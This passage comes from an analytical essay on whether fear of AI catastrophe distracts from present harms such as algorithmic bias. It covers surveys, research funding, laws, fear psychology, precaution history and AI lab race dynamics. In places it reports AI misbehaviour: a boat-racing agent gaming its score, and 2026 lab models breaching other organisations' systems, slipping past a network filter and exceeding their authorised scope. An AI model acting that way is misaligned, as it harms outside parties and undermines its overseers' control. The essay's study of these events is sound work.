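| Capability to cause immediate risks | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Capability to cause immediate risks | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
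| Likelihood of immediate risks | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood of immediate risks | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate risks | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact of immediate risks | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The headlines changed people's views of catastrophe as expected. Most ratings of immediate risks rose slightly, though they should have fallen if the headlines had also distracted people from present harms. The only clear change in these ratings was an increase in Study 1.

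The exception is the drop of 0.42 points in Study 2, which just missed the usual standard for statistical significance. People who had read about extinction may have thought that bias mattered less by comparison. But the larger Study 3 didn't repeat the result. Its figures imply a margin of error of about 0.3 points either way, so the true effect there could be anywhere from a fall of 0.2 to a rise of 0.4. A simple average of the two studies gives a fall of about 0.15 on a ten-point scale, so if there is an effect, it is small.

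People in every group thought AI was more capable of causing immediate risks than existential ones, and more likely to do so. They rated the impact of the two about equally, which is surprising if existential risk means the end of humanity. Perhaps they imagined something milder, or rated anything bad as high impact. Either way, the impact ratings are a rough measure of what people care about.

### What a survey can't show

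Hoes cautiously concluded in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios* that discussing long-term risks doesn't automatically make people less alert to present ones. This is a good answer to the claim that people who fear future AI can't also worry about bias, but a weaker answer to the strongest version of the distraction argument.

People in the experiment could rate every risk highly because they didn't have to choose between risks, as a minister deciding between two bills would. Hoes and Gilardi also asked some participants to rank risks and to sign a petition for responsible AI. Those tasks are closer to real choices, but the article's test of the distraction hypothesis uses the ratings.

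The design also leaves out competition for news space. The control group read nothing, so the study could not test what happens when stories about extinction replace stories about bias. In practice, an editor who runs five stories on extinction may drop five on welfare algorithms. Readers may then be just as worried about bias as before but never learn about the next scandal like the Dutch one.

The experiment also cannot show what happens over several years, because participants read a few headlines only once. A graduate student who reads about AI takeover every week may decide to work on that risk instead of on fairness, and a few hundred such decisions could change a research field even if public opinion stayed the same.

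### Grunewald and Friedrich

Two earlier pieces of evidence support the same conclusion as the survey, though Häggström considers both inconclusive. In late 2023, Erich Grunewald, who works on AI governance and is closer to the safety side, used five kinds of evidence to examine what had happened to AI ethics since that spring's open letters.

He began with policy, where Biden's order dealt with present harms at length and members of Congress had introduced bills on deepfakes, privacy and workers' rights. Britain's AI Safety Summit in November 2023 was some evidence against his view, because three of its four roundtables on risks covered subjects connected to existential risk. He gave this less weight than the order because international meetings naturally discuss global dangers.

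Google searches for algorithmic bias, and for most of the well-known critics and institutes in AI ethics, held steady or rose. Grunewald also estimated the effect of interest in existential risk on other searches, after allowing for interest in AI generally. For most topics he couldn't distinguish the effect from zero. It seemed to raise interest in the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, and lower interest in copyright. These estimates assume that nothing else drove both kinds of search, which he admitted was unrealistic.

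Leading critics also gained Twitter followers faster during the wave of publicity about extinction. Some of this growth may have come from the dispute itself. Critics become better known when newspapers quote them against warnings of extinction, but they spend those interviews talking about that risk rather than present harms.

Funding is more direct evidence. In 2021 the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League $570,000 over five years, and in August 2023 it gave $1.33 million over three, nearly four times as much a year. Ford's yearly support for DAIR rose from about $330,000 to $550,000. In November 2023, ten American philanthropies promised more than $200 million for work on present harms. But foundations take months to approve grants, so they may have made some of these decisions before the letters.

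Grunewald's last comparison was with environmentalism, where concern about a future climate catastrophe exists alongside work on present pollution. He doubted that this proved much, because air pollution already contributes to about a tenth of deaths worldwide, and one could argue that concern about climate change has taken attention from it.

In 2023, Friedrich ran an experiment with only 82 people, who were students according to BlueDot Impact's *Are AI safety and AI ethics memetic rivals*. Some answered questions about AI safety before questions about bias, and others did the reverse. *More evidence x-risk amplifies action against current AI* reports that students who thought about safety first supported policies against bias more, with an effect of 0.23 on a standardized scale. Thinking about either subject first didn't lower concern about the other. People who worried more about one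 tended to worry more about the other, with a correlation of 0.28.

With so few students, the true correlation could easily be as low as 0.07 or as high as 0.47. Friedrich measured how important people thought the problem was, their support for policies, and their support for research funding, and looked for effects in both directions. If that meant six tests, there was about a 1 in 4 chance that at least one would look significant by luck. The experiment is mainly useful as a hint, which the much larger Zurich studies later partly supported.

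### Papers and grants

More recent figures cover research itself. In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller searched more than 102,000 papers from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025, using keywords and then a language model, and found 6,442 on safety or ethics. Of these, 45.9 percent were purely about ethics, 44.6 percent purely about safety, and the rest combined them. The yearly total rose from 510 in 2020 to 1,871 in 2024. The 2025 total is lower, but it leaves out two of the largest conferences, whose papers weren't yet available.

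Research on present harms accounts for nearly half the papers, so fear of future AI is unlikely to have deprived it of attention. But a six-year total can hide a recent decline, and two of the 12 conferences specialize in ethics and fairness, which may raise that share. The study also omits company reports and unreviewed papers, where a lot of safety research appears. And many "safety" papers are about making systems reliable in unfamiliar conditions, which a researcher might work on without any fear of extinction.

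The clearest finding is that more than 80 percent of collaborations were between people in the same camp. Just 5 percent of the papers accounted for over 85 percent of the connections between the two camps, and when Roytburg and Miller removed the 100 best-connected authors from their analysis, the separation increased. The dispute may be doing harm by keeping the camps apart, even if neither has lost money. A safety researcher who knows how to find the cause of a model's behaviour could help someone auditing a hiring program, but the two may never meet.

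Karthikeyan and Boudourides counted grants and policy documents as well as papers. The table gives their results.

| | Robot rights and moral status | Reducing bias |
|---|---|---|
| Publications | 9,694 | 8,769 |
| Separate grants | 1,384 | 3,808 |
| Grants per publication | 0.14 | 0.43 |
| Policy documents | 136 | 902 |
| Policy documents per publication | 0.014 | 0.103 |

Research on bias received about three times as many grants per paper as research on robot rights and had more than seven times the presence in policy. This is evidence against the suspicion that speculation about machines has taken money from work on bias. Karthikeyan and Boudourides nevertheless call the gap a blind spot, because philosophers write about as much on robots as others do on bias, while institutions put far more into bias. By this measure, funders could reduce the blind spot by giving more money to research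 on robot rights, which is surely not what Karthikeyan and Boudourides want.

The figures count grants rather than dollars, and philosophers can often write a paper without a grant. The figures also don't cover takeover directly. A better test would follow the same funders over time to see whether those who started paying for work on catastrophe cut their spending on bias more than similar funders who didn't.

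### Have rules on bias lost out to rules on powerful models?

Laws are the most important test of whether fear of future AI distracts from present harms, because legislatures have limited time and their decisions bind everyone. The European Union's AI Act seems at first to support the distraction argument. Its duties for "high-risk" systems cover programs that help decide who gets a job, a loan or a welfare payment. The EU has postponed these duties to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. But enforcement against the makers of general-purpose models, the kind people fear might one day escape control, began in August 2026.

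But industry pressure and worries about competitiveness explain the difference better than fear of future AI does. The officials who proposed the delay said that the technical standards weren't ready and that European companies needed simpler rules, not that extinction was more urgent. The number of companies affected may also matter. Only a few build the most powerful models, while thousands of employers, banks and suppliers would have to comply with the high-risk rules and had good reason to lobby for more time.

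*More evidence x-risk amplifies action against current AI* suggests that the 2023 pause letter may have hastened the EU AI Act by prompting a group of members of the European Parliament to respond with a letter of their own. The members were sceptical about existential risk, but the alarm over it gave them an occasion to press for rules they wanted anyway.

The most useful case in the United States is Colorado, which passed a broad law against algorithmic discrimination in 2024. The governor signed it while warning about its effect on the technology industry, and businesses complained about the cost. In August 2025 legislators postponed its start from February to June 2026 to give themselves time to revise it. Colorado had no law on the most powerful models at the time, so such a law can't have displaced the bias law. Later that year, the White House criticized Colorado's law by name in an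 order against state AI laws, claiming that it might force models to give false answers. This is opposition to bias rules themselves, and it would exist even if nobody had worried about an AI takeover.

California looks more like a case of displacement, although it gained protection against both future and present dangers. In September 2025 Governor Newsom signed a law requiring the largest developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. A few weeks later, he vetoed a bill to limit how employers use automated systems to discipline and dismiss workers. He objected that it would burden businesses using even harmless tools, much as companies elsewhere complain about bias rules. New state regulations against discrimination by automated hiring systems took effect the same month, so workers gained some protection, though less than they had asked for.

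Laws in Illinois and New York give little support to the argument that fear of future AI distracts from present harms. A year after the statement on extinction, Illinois legislators passed a law against discriminatory use of AI in employment, which took effect in January 2026. New York City has required bias audits of hiring software since July 2023. New York State added a law on the most powerful models in 2025 and left the city's rule in place.

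Fear of future AI could still take attention from present harms in less visible ways. A politician who has just won a hard fight with industry over powerful models may not want another over hiring software. Companies may also accept a law that applies to five developers more readily than one that applies to 5,000 employers, and then point to it as proof that the government has dealt with AI. The reasons officials give in public wouldn't reveal either effect. Finding them would require tracing which bills legislators and campaigners dropped, when they did so, and what they worked on instead.

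## Does fear lead to good decisions?

Fear can draw someone's attention to a real danger and still lead them to handle it badly, like a swimmer who panics in a current. Psychologists have studied this effect in experiments, and there is also a record of what scientists, governments and AI companies have done when afraid.

### How fear changes judgement

*Risk Perception and Affect* (2006) distinguishes two ways of dealing with danger. "Risk as feelings" is a quick, instinctive reaction, while "risk as analysis" relies on logic and evidence. The paper calls reliance on feelings the affect heuristic, in which people go by how they feel about something instead of working out how dangerous it is.

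In a 2000 study, the psychologists Melissa Finucane, Paul Slovic and colleagues gave people information about the risks or the benefits of technologies such as nuclear power. People who read that the benefits were high tended to lower their estimate of the risks, although they had learned nothing new about them. Someone who dreads AI may similarly underrate its potential benefits for patients, just as an investor who loves it may underrate its dangers.

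Strong feelings also make people less sensitive to probability, which Sunstein calls probability neglect. In a 2001 study, Yuval Rottenstreich and Christopher Hsee asked students how much they would pay to avoid losing $20. The typical answer was $1 if the chance of the loss was 1 percent and $18 if it was 99 percent. To avoid a painful electric shock, students would pay $7 at 1 percent and $10 at 99 percent. The payments were hypothetical, but a person who dreads extinction may similarly feel much the same about a 0.1 percent chance of it as about a 10 percent chance, even though the measure in the earlier example was worth taking at 10 percent and not at 0.1 percent.

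People also judge how likely something is by how easily they can think of examples. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, many Americans drove instead of flying. The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer estimated that this caused about 1,500 more road deaths over the next year. No AI takeover has happened, but films make one easy to picture. *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid* describes a 2023 experiment with short invented stories about AI, and concludes that the usual findings about risk communication seem to apply to AI risk. A danger that is slow or dull, by contrast, may frighten people too little.

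### What calculation misses

Sunstein would correct these mistakes with cost-benefit analysis. The philosopher Sabine Roeser, in *Moral Emotions as Guide to Acceptable Risk*, thinks this would lose something valuable. She starts from Slovic's finding that members of the public gave estimates close to the experts' when asked how many people a technology kills each year, but disagreed with them about how risky it was. Experts mostly meant annual deaths by "risk", while the public also cared about considerations such as whether people had chosen the risk, whether those who bore it got the benefits, and whether the technology could cause a single catastrophe. Slovic eventually listed 18 of these considerations, many of which moral philosophers also take seriously.

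Roeser argues that emotions are how people notice moral problems with a risk, such as a lack of consent or an unfair share of the harm. An analyst could estimate the wages lost by the women Alder's program rejected. Someone who felt indignant on their behalf would also notice that they never agreed to let a program score them, and that the firm kept the savings while they were harmed by the errors. Similarly, even a person who thinks a 1 percent risk to everyone's lives is acceptable might ask who gave a laboratory permission to take it.

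She also cites the neurologist Antonio Damasio's work with patients who had lost their emotions through brain damage. They did as well as ever on intelligence tests and still knew in the abstract that lying was wrong, but they behaved badly in everyday life and took reckless risks in a gambling experiment. This is some evidence that people need emotions to make sensible decisions, but it doesn't show that any particular fear is sensible.

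Roeser accepts this, and is more doubtful about fear than about sympathy or indignation. Fear can point to a real threat, but it can also be a phobia that persists despite any amount of evidence, like many people's fear of flying. She proposes correcting emotions with facts and with other emotions, for example by imagining how a decision looks to the people it affects. In a later talk, Roeser (2019) said that science and statistics should inform emotions to prevent probability neglect, and emotions should inform decisions to prevent "complexity neglect".

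She gives an example of a government that did neither. Dutch officials planned to store carbon dioxide underground at Barendrecht. Experts told worried residents that there was no risk and dismissed their objections as emotional. When resistance grew too strong, the government moved the plan to the province of Groningen, where people also rejected it. Politicians then gave up before anyone had properly debated the plan. Officials had ignored people's fear and later given in to it without ever finding out what they were afraid of.

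Her case is harder to make when the fear is of an AI takeover. Hayenhjelm (2020), in *Are Moral Emotions Key to Informed Risk Decisions?*, questions how far moral knowledge about risk depends on emotion. According to Roeser's reply, Hayenhjelm finds the idea plausible for concrete, immediate circumstances. Unlike a rejected applicant's situation, human extinction caused by a machine that nobody has built is not concrete, so emotion has less to respond to. Emotion may still help people see that a laboratory is imposing a risk on them without their consent, but they can't use it to judge how large the risk is.

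### Does frightening people work?

Campaigners often use fear to persuade, for example by showing a smoker's blackened lungs on a poster. In 2015 Melanie Tannenbaum, Dolores Albarracín and colleagues published a meta-analysis of these fear appeals. It combined 127 articles, which covered 248 separate samples and 27,372 people. According to the University of Illinois' *There is something to fear* (2015), the experiments dated from 1962 to 2014.

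On average, fear appeals changed attitudes, intentions and behaviour in the intended direction by 0.29 standard deviations, which is a fairly small effect. If the results follow a bell curve, the average person who saw a frightening message ended up further in the intended direction than about 61 percent of the comparison group, instead of the 50 percent expected if the messages had no effect. Messages worked better when they told people what they could do about the danger, and when the action was needed only once, such as getting a vaccination. Albarracín said there were "no identifiable circumstances" in which fear appeals backfired.

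Other researchers disagree, and *Fear appeals to promote better health behaviors* traces the dispute back decades. *Going with the Grain of Cognition* warns that people may deny a frightening risk or stop listening, especially if they feel unable to follow the advice. *Misinformation lingers in memory* mentions a study by Brendan Nyhan and colleagues in which pictures of sick children strengthened parents' false belief that vaccines cause autism. One such result is compatible with fear appeals having a positive effect on average, but it is a reason to test a message before relying on it.

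Changing what people do is also harder than changing what they think. *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns* reviewed 54 articles and found only one that measured behaviour. In that study, adding a fear appeal to a flipchart about tetanus made no difference to how many people got vaccinated.

Almost all of this evidence is about health, where a frightened person can usually do something to reduce the danger. Someone who fears tetanus can get vaccinated. An ordinary voter who fears an AI takeover can sign a petition or write to a politician, but neither will make her noticeably safer. The head of an AI laboratory can delay a release. If the health findings apply to AI, fear of future AI should do the most good among the few people who can directly reduce the risk.

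### Why extinction hasn't mobilised the public

Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, argue that warnings of extinction haven't produced a mass movement and probably won't. They give three psychological reasons. People avoid reminders of their own death, they underestimate exponential growth, and they find it hard to engage with dangers unlike anything in their own lives.

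They also tested 18 messages, three on each of six themes, on 1,063 Americans in October 2025. In each of 15 questions, participants saw four messages and chose the most and least compelling, so they couldn't rate everything highly. Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children. Messages about existential risk came last overall, but fourth among people aged 18 to 24.

The result doesn't favour campaigners against bias either. Messages about inequality were among those that people tended to pick as least persuasive. Trippenbach and colleagues suggest that stories of AI bias may seem as remote from daily life as stories of extinction. In their account, the public responded most strongly to reports of teenagers who killed themselves after long conversations with chatbots. Searches for "AI regulation" were close to zero until those reports appeared in August 2025.

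The test ranked messages against one another, so the message in last place might still persuade some people. It recorded which messages people found compelling, not whether anyone later signed or wrote anything. It also did not test the three psychological explanations, and the first fits poorly with the finding that frightening health messages, many of them about death, usually work. The researchers work for organisations that campaign or advise on such issues, which may have affected what they looked for.

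The forum post *extinction risk is not the right first sentence* compares support for two campaigns. PauseAI, which campaigns against extinction risk, drew about 300 people to its largest protest, in London in February 2026. Around the same time, more than 1,800 people signed a petition against a single data centre in a small Pennsylvania town. But signing a petition takes much less effort than joining a march. The post also says that concern about loss of control fell from 67 to 36 percent in two years, citing the Seismic Foundation, where Trippenbach works. But Trippenbach and colleagues report that this concern has held steady at around 60 percent, so the fall is doubtful.

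An argument may persuade people when a slogan doesn't. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a survey at a Harvard talk and discussion. The audience's median estimate of the existential risk from advanced AI, if nobody restrains its development, rose from 50 to 70 percent. People who knew less about the subject changed their minds more. But an audience that starts at 50 percent is not typical, and people who chose to attend may have been unusually ready to listen. The survey also measured only what people believed, not whether they acted on it.

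### Asilomar

In 1971 the biochemist Paul Berg planned to insert DNA from a monkey virus that causes tumours in rodents into a type of bacterium that lives in the human gut. Another biologist, Robert Pollack, asked him what would happen if the bacteria escaped and gave people cancer. Berg postponed the experiment. In July 1974 he and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to hold off on the most worrying experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different organisms. As far as anyone knows, scientists complied.

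In February 1975 about 140 people, most of them scientists, met at Asilomar in California and replaced the moratorium with graded precautions. The more dangerous an experiment seemed, the more secure the laboratory had to be, and for some experiments researchers had to use bacteria too weak to survive outside it. They ruled out a few experiments entirely. The US National Institutes of Health turned these proposals into guidelines in 1976 and relaxed them over the following years.

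Nobody has recorded the harm that Berg and his colleagues feared. As with the warnings about algorithmic bias, this could mean that the precautions worked or that the danger was never serious. The evidence is better here, because researchers later did far more of this work under looser rules, still without the feared harm. The danger was probably smaller than it had seemed. James Watson, who had signed the letter, later regretted doing so.

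Even so, the decision looks reasonable. The moratorium lasted only about seven months, and scientists used the time to find precautions that let most of the work continue. They could loosen those precautions as they learned more. They feared a specific accident and knew how to make it less likely.

AI companies would find this harder to copy. Most of the scientists worked in universities and other public institutions and didn't stand to lose billions of dollars by waiting. Berg later pointed out that people with commercial interests would be less free to speak openly. The meeting also left biological weapons off its agenda, so it offers little guidance on a technology that governments want for military use.

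### How often are alarms false?

A few famous cases can't show whether precaution usually turns out to be unnecessary. In *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, written for the European Environment Agency's 2013 report on early warnings, Hansen and Tickner examined 88 cases that critics had described as over-regulation. They counted a case as a false positive only if a government had acted on a suspected risk and later evidence showed with "high confidence" (at least 67 percent) that the risk wasn't there.

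Only four of the 88 cases qualified. About a third involved real risks, and the evidence for another third was still unsettled. In the rest, governments had never acted, critics had looked at only one of several risks, or the precaution had created a risk of its own.

One of the four was the American response to swine flu. In January 1976 twelve soldiers at Fort Dix, in New Jersey, fell ill and one died. The virus resembled the one that had killed tens of millions of people in 1918 and 1919, and no new strain had ever appeared without causing a major epidemic. President Ford decided to vaccinate the whole population. About 40 million people had the vaccine before the programme stopped. The epidemic never came, and the programme caused some deaths.

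A member of the advisory committee had suggested making the vaccine and storing it until there were clearer signs of an epidemic. The committee never properly discussed this. Some members reportedly talked it over during a break and decided distributing the vaccine would take too long. They might have been right, since in 1957 health workers had given only about a quarter of the doses before massive outbreaks began. But storing the vaccine would have mostly preserved the option to vaccinate people later, at much less risk, and officials who were eager to act gave it little thought.

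Hansen and Tickner conclude that the fear of false alarms is "misplaced". Their conclusion rests on a count of false alarms first published in *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health* (Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner, 2007). Louis Anthony Cox disputed that count in *Regulatory False Positives* (2007), objecting that Hansen and his colleagues called risks "real" on weak grounds, for example by treating regulators' deliberately cautious assumptions as measurements. With criteria like these, one could classify a nonexistent risk as real and so find few false alarms.

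If all the unsettled cases turned out to be harmless, false alarms would make up more than a third of the list instead of one in 22. Neither figure is the rate at which precautions prove unnecessary, because the list contains only cases that somebody had already complained about. Finding that rate would require tracking every precaution from the start.

The review also counts only regulations, not fears. After a small 1998 study suggested a link between autism and the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine, fewer British parents had their children vaccinated. Large studies found no such link. The case is one of the clearest examples of fear leading people to a bad decision, but it isn't among the four because no government had restricted the vaccine.

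Fear led to a better decision about bacon. In the 1970s, American scientists found that the nitrites in cured meat can form chemicals that cause cancer. But nitrites also prevent botulism, which is often fatal. The government considered both risks and, rather than ban nitrites, made producers use less and add a form of vitamin C that blocks the harmful reaction. Nitrite levels in cured meat later fell by about four-fifths, with no loss of protection against botulism.

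### Building the thing you fear

People who fear a weapon sometimes build it first. Many of the physicists who worked on the atomic bomb joined because they feared that Germany would get one. By the end of 1944 it was clear that Germany was nowhere near building one, but Joseph Rotblat was the only scientist known to have left the project for that reason.

OpenAI began with a similar fear. In May 2015 Sam Altman wrote to Elon Musk that it was almost certainly impossible to stop people from developing AI, so it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first". He suggested a "Manhattan Project" for AI. The email became public through Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. In its founding announcement that December, OpenAI put it more gently, saying that a leading research institution should care more about a good outcome for everyone than about its own interests.

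OpenAI's founders soon had the same fear about one of their own. In 2017 Ilya Sutskever and Greg Brockman told Musk that they shared his worry that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google's DeepMind, could create a dictatorship with artificial general intelligence (a machine as capable as people at most tasks). They added that the structure Musk wanted for OpenAI could let him do the same. In its 2018 charter, OpenAI tried to limit the danger of a race by promising to stop competing with a careful rival that was close to building such a machine, and to help it instead.

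In 2021 a group of employees left OpenAI to start Anthropic. In *Core Views on AI Safety* (2023), the company warned that a race could lead firms or countries to release systems nobody can trust. It also argued that some safety research is possible only on the most powerful models, so a careful company has to build them. Anthropic says it held back the first version of Claude in 2022 and began releasing it once other companies' public models had nearly caught up.

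Such fears can feed each other, as in a hypothetical case where two laboratories, Cedar and Dogwood, each believe their own system would be safer than the other's. If both take their time, the risk of catastrophe is 2 percent. If both rush, it is 10 percent. If only one rushes, it will finish first. Each laboratory believes the risk would then be 6 percent if it finished first and 14 percent if the other did.

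If Cedar expects Dogwood to wait, it should wait too, since a 2 percent risk is better than 6. If it expects Dogwood to rush, it should rush too, since 10 percent is better than 14. Let *p* be the chance that Dogwood rushes. Cedar expects a risk of 2 + 12*p* percent if it waits and 6 + 4*p* percent if it rushes, so rushing looks safer whenever *p* is above one half. Dogwood reasons the same way. Both could do the arithmetic correctly and still end up with a 10 percent risk, although each would prefer 2.

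The example leaves out profit and pride, which also make people rush and are easy to mistake for a duty to get there first. Each laboratory also assumes that it is the safer one, and they can't both be right. But if a reckless laboratory will go ahead whatever anyone does, a careful competitor may reduce the danger. This is the best defence of Anthropic's decision. It is hard to say whether it has worked, because nobody knows how fast the others would have moved without it.

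Competition has weakened at least one of Anthropic's commitments. In February, Semafor (2026) reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* that the company had dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Under the new policy, it would pause only if it had a significant lead over its competitors.

### Clark, Sacks and the charge of fearmongering

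Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic and its head of policy at the time, defended fear of AI in a speech at a conference in Berkeley. In *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear*, Clark (2025) recalls seeing shapes in his dark bedroom as a child, then turning on the light and feeling relieved that they were only a pile of clothes on a chair. With AI, he says, people have turned on the light and found a real creature. He describes himself as both optimistic about how far the technology will go and "deeply afraid".

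One of Clark's reasons is a problem that he and Dario Amodei, now Anthropic's chief executive, described in 2016. A program that OpenAI had trained to play a boat-racing game drove in circles instead of finishing the race, hitting the same targets and catching fire, because this earned more points. Clark thinks today's language models have the same basic problem and far greater abilities. He adds that AI has started to write parts of the code for its successors.

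The day after Clark published the speech in October 2025, David Sacks, an investor and then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic on X of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Regulatory capture means an industry shapes regulation to serve its own interests. Sacks mainly blamed the company for a rush of state laws that he said was damaging startups.

This argument has some merit. Large companies can usually afford lawyers and safety teams more easily than small ones, and a company that calls its product frighteningly powerful is also advertising it. Anthropic supported California's 2025 law on the most powerful models, which requires the kind of safety plans Anthropic already published. The law therefore cost Anthropic less than it would cost a competitor that had no such plans.

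But the law's heaviest duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, as Amodei pointed out in reply, so they don't reach most startups. In his speech, Clark wanted the public to force companies to share data on jobs, monitor their effects on mental health and publish details of misaligned systems. He also wanted the industry to listen more to unions and religious leaders. None of this would keep competitors out of the market, as an expensive licence might. He had been worrying about the boat in 2016, years before Anthropic had anything to sell. He may be sincere and still benefit from the rules he supports, while Sacks, as a technology investor, had an interest in lighter rules.

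In the speech, Clark says that anyone who believes the creature isn't real is "guaranteed to lose", but he doesn't consider what people lose by treating a pile of clothes as a creature. He says in an introduction to the published version that his argument doesn't depend on whether AI is self-aware. Yet in the speech he argues that because the systems are increasingly self-aware, they will "surely" come to think about how they might want to be designed. His boat example supports a fear of badly chosen goals, but not the prediction that AI systems will think about their own design. Ingram (2025) notes in *Should we be afraid of AI?* that Clark reached no firm conclusion about how imminent the danger is.

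*AI as Normal Technology*, by Narayanan and Kapoor (Knight First Amendment Institute), takes the opposite view, that AI is a tool people can and should keep under control without drastic policies. They would presumably say that Clark's image relies on the affect heuristic, since picturing a creature already makes a listener somewhat afraid. But the word "tool" is reassuring and can influence judgement in the same way.

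Clark's fear also leads him to a less cautious view. In the same newsletter, he discusses research showing that AI can redesign dangerous proteins so that screening software doesn't recognise them. He expects that somebody will have to build the biggest model in the world to screen orders for DNA. He thinks that sometimes only "a good guy with an even bigger AI gun" can stop an armed villain, and Cedar and Dogwood could each claim to be that good guy.

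### What made laboratories pause in 2026?

No leading laboratory stopped training because of the 2023 pause letter. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic paused some work within weeks of discovering that their models had broken into other organisations' systems.

The table shows the main decisions and what preceded them. OpenAI described its August pauses in *Path to Astra* (2026), and Anthropic described its own in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). Reuters reported OpenAI's warning about Astra, its most advanced model at the time, and the later decision on GPT-6.1 Astra. Press Trust of India reported the September pause.

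| Decision | What came before it |
|---|---|
| OpenAI pauses internal work on Astra that lacks stronger controls (7 August) | OpenAI can't rule out that Astra has "critical" hacking abilities |
| OpenAI pauses some training of its latest models for two weeks (announced 18 August) | The attack on Hugging Face in July |
| Anthropic pauses riskier training tasks for several weeks (announced 31 August) | Its models had breached three organisations during tests |
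| OpenAI pauses other training and testing in which its most capable models use tools (by 25 September) | An agent got past a network filter on 20 September |
| OpenAI shelves the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra (reported 28 September) | In internal tests, the model didn't reliably stay within its authorised scope |

Most of these decisions followed actual events, though accounts of the September pause differ. The Associated Press linked that pause to earlier incidents in which OpenAI's agents had probed US government websites. The clearest case is Anthropic, which loosened its promise to pause in February, when forecasts of catastrophe were as alarming as ever. By the end of August, after the breaches, it had paused some of its work.

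But the incidents alone don't explain why the companies stopped training. The damage to Hugging Face was limited, and companies repair ordinary security failures without halting their research. Pausing training makes sense if you expect the next model to be harder to contain. The warning about Astra on 7 August was explicitly about what the model might be able to do. The incidents seem to have made an old fear concrete, as the research on vividness would lead one to expect. They also gave the companies something definite to fix.

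A company whose agents have broken into another firm may fear lawsuits, regulators and customers as well as an AI takeover. By September the Federal Trade Commission was investigating the industry and a US senator was investigating OpenAI. No public document shows how much each of these fears mattered.

The early pauses were also short. OpenAI restarted its largest planned training run on 28 August and began releasing Astra on 3 September. Its new safeguards may have been good enough, or competitive pressure may have led it to resume. The second pause, three weeks later, makes the first explanation somewhat less likely.

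On 12 September Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He called for outside evaluators inside the laboratories, coordination between companies on the pace of progress, and cooperation between countries. Anthropic committed to the evaluators, and Altman said OpenAI would do the same. Mark Zuckerberg suggested that the industry didn't need to slow down together, although Meta had delayed one of its models over safety and security concerns. At the end of the month, President Trump promised never to "stifle" AI.

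Evaluators could help Cedar and Dogwood. If each laboratory could trust a report that the other was taking its time, each might lower its estimate of *p* below one half, and waiting would become the safer choice for both. They would also need the same assurance about every other laboratory that might finish first, including those in China.

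## Does fear of future AI give a reason to correct bias now?

The pauses of 2026 did not help people whom biased hiring programs had already rejected. But Alder's directors repaired such a program because they feared future AI. A critic could say that this makes little sense, because fixing a small problem now does not protect anyone from a much larger, unrelated danger.

The directors could reply that a biased system does more damage as it becomes more powerful and widely used. They could add that bias is an early case of AI failing to do what people intend, and that rules written to prevent bias could later help control more dangerous systems.

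### Does bias get worse as AI spreads?

Suppose a qualified woman applies to ten firms, and at each firm a different manager has a 1 in 5 chance of rejecting her because she is a woman. If the managers decide independently, the chance that all ten reject her for this reason is about 1 in 10 million. Now suppose all ten firms use the same program, which has a 1 in 5 chance of rejecting her because she is a woman. She still loses two interviews on average, but the chance that she loses all ten is now 1 in 5.

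Many employers buy their software from the same few vendors. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) says that virtually all Fortune 500 companies use screening software from one firm, Workday. In June 2026 a federal judge in California ruled that Workday must face class-action claims of discrimination against black applicants, women and older workers. The ruling doesn't settle whether the claims are true.

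Human reviewers may not catch the errors. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) describes an experiment by Wilson and colleagues in which 528 people screened résumés with a simulated AI that preferred some races. Even when the AI was moderately biased, people followed its recommendations up to 90 percent of the time.

The argument also assumes that today's bias will persist in future systems, and the best evidence on this is mixed. Gao and colleagues gave 14 language models pairs of invented candidates for about 6,000 real job advertisements. The candidates in each pair differed only in whether their names were typical of black or white Americans, and the model had to answer "yes" or "no" to a phone interview. GPT-3.5-turbo, from 2023, favoured white names by 2.1 percentage points and men by 1.9. None of the later models significantly favoured white or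 male candidates. Most leaned towards black or female candidates, by up to 3 points on race and 5.8 on sex, and GPT-5.4-mini, from March 2026, showed no clear gap on either.

Someone who tried in 2023 to protect black applicants from future language models would have prepared for the wrong bias. But the study included only one model from 2023, so the evidence that the bias changed direction depends on that model's result. The test was also simple, and models that look fair in a simple test can be biased in a more realistic one.

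The argument from reach therefore supports testing every new model more than it supports expecting one repair to last. It also has little to do with a takeover. Birch's directors could accept all of it, since it concerns more of the same harm they already care about.

### Is bias a small case of losing control?

Amazon's engineers wanted a program that could recognise good job candidates, but it learned from the data to prefer men. In Häggström's argument that AI could take over, a far more powerful machine also ends up with goals its makers didn't choose. If the two failures have a common cause, learning to fix the bias might help with the larger failure.

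*AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020), a research agenda about AI and human survival, observes that most work relevant to existential safety is also relevant to smaller problems of safety and ethics. Alder's directors need the converse, that work on bias helps with existential safety, but this doesn't follow. Most astronaut training would also make an office worker fitter, but that doesn't mean most exercise that makes an office worker fitter would prepare someone for space.

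The idea also applies only to unintended bias. The Dutch tax office chose nationality as an input to its risk scores. To that extent, the program worked as officials had designed it, and one that followed their instructions more closely would have discriminated just as much.

### Karvonen and Marks on screening job applicants

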